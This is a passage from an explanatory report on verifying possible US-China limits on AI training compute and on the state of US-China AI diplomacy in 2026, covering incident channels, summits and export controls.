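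The United States would probably give up more in the second step, since the common limit would let China train up to the American level. If China left after a year, the United States could start larger runs again but could not undo China's progress. China might worry more about the list of sites, since many large American data centers are already publicly known. A government that fears air strikes or sabotage cannot hide a building again once its rival knows where it is.

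The third step contains most of the restraint, but if algorithms became ten times as efficient during the second step, a limit one-tenth as high would not reduce AI capabilities. Governments would therefore have to set the third step's limit shortly before that step began.

Continuous monitoring also carries the greatest risk. If its rival quit the agreement, a country could resume training having lost months, but it could never recover leaked weights. The third step would therefore begin only after the monitoring equipment had passed a security test, rather than on a fixed date. Engineers from both countries would try to break into the equipment while it guarded worthless test models. Technical staff would then report whether it had passed, much as inspectors' findings opened the way to sanctions relief for Iran in 2016.

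The least revealing measures are broadly also the closest to ready, which suits a staged schedule. The drawback is the long wait before the third step. If the equipment takes five years, the second step would have to last far longer than the one year in the table, and the pause in Gan's main example failed after less than two years. During the second step, the limit would allow training as large as today's, and algorithms would improve every year. The two governments could start trials of the equipment during the first step, or before any agreement, since testing it on worthless models would not require either side to stop anything.

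### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but neither government has announced negotiations over a limit on AI capability, training compute or chip numbers.

American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in New York in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, connects those talks to a near-clash that CNN had reported two days earlier. That spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst rejected the report. The commentary bases the connection mainly on the order of the dates, and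 neither government has publicly linked the two events.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and on 25 and 26 September their governments published nearly identical terms, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

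The incident channel lacks some basic rules. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat, and that China wanted reciprocal terms so that the United States could not define the term alone. As late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would also depend on honest reporting. Harack and colleagues judge that the detection of emergencies inside computer systems cannot be verified today and might become verifiable after five years of work.

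The published agendas for November did not include limits either. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed three likely topics in a post carried by Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

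Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That rule would govern how armies use AI but would not limit how capable the models become. It would also be hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years.

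BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The article is weaker evidence than the leaders' own statements, and the phrase does not specify any limit. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November or produced separate results.

Chips remain outside the AI talks. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative said in September that American export controls were not on the agenda. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved after the leaders met. The dispute would make even the first step of the illustrative schedule difficult, because China would have to reveal its chip total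 to the government that is trying to keep it down.

The dialogue could still lead to something more demanding. In the Chinese outlet Caixin in November, Gilad Abiri suggests that it should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would require both governments to agree on tests and on how to check the results. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs for verification tools, including joint work by national AI safety institutes. The planned exchange on testing methods would be a natural place to start one.
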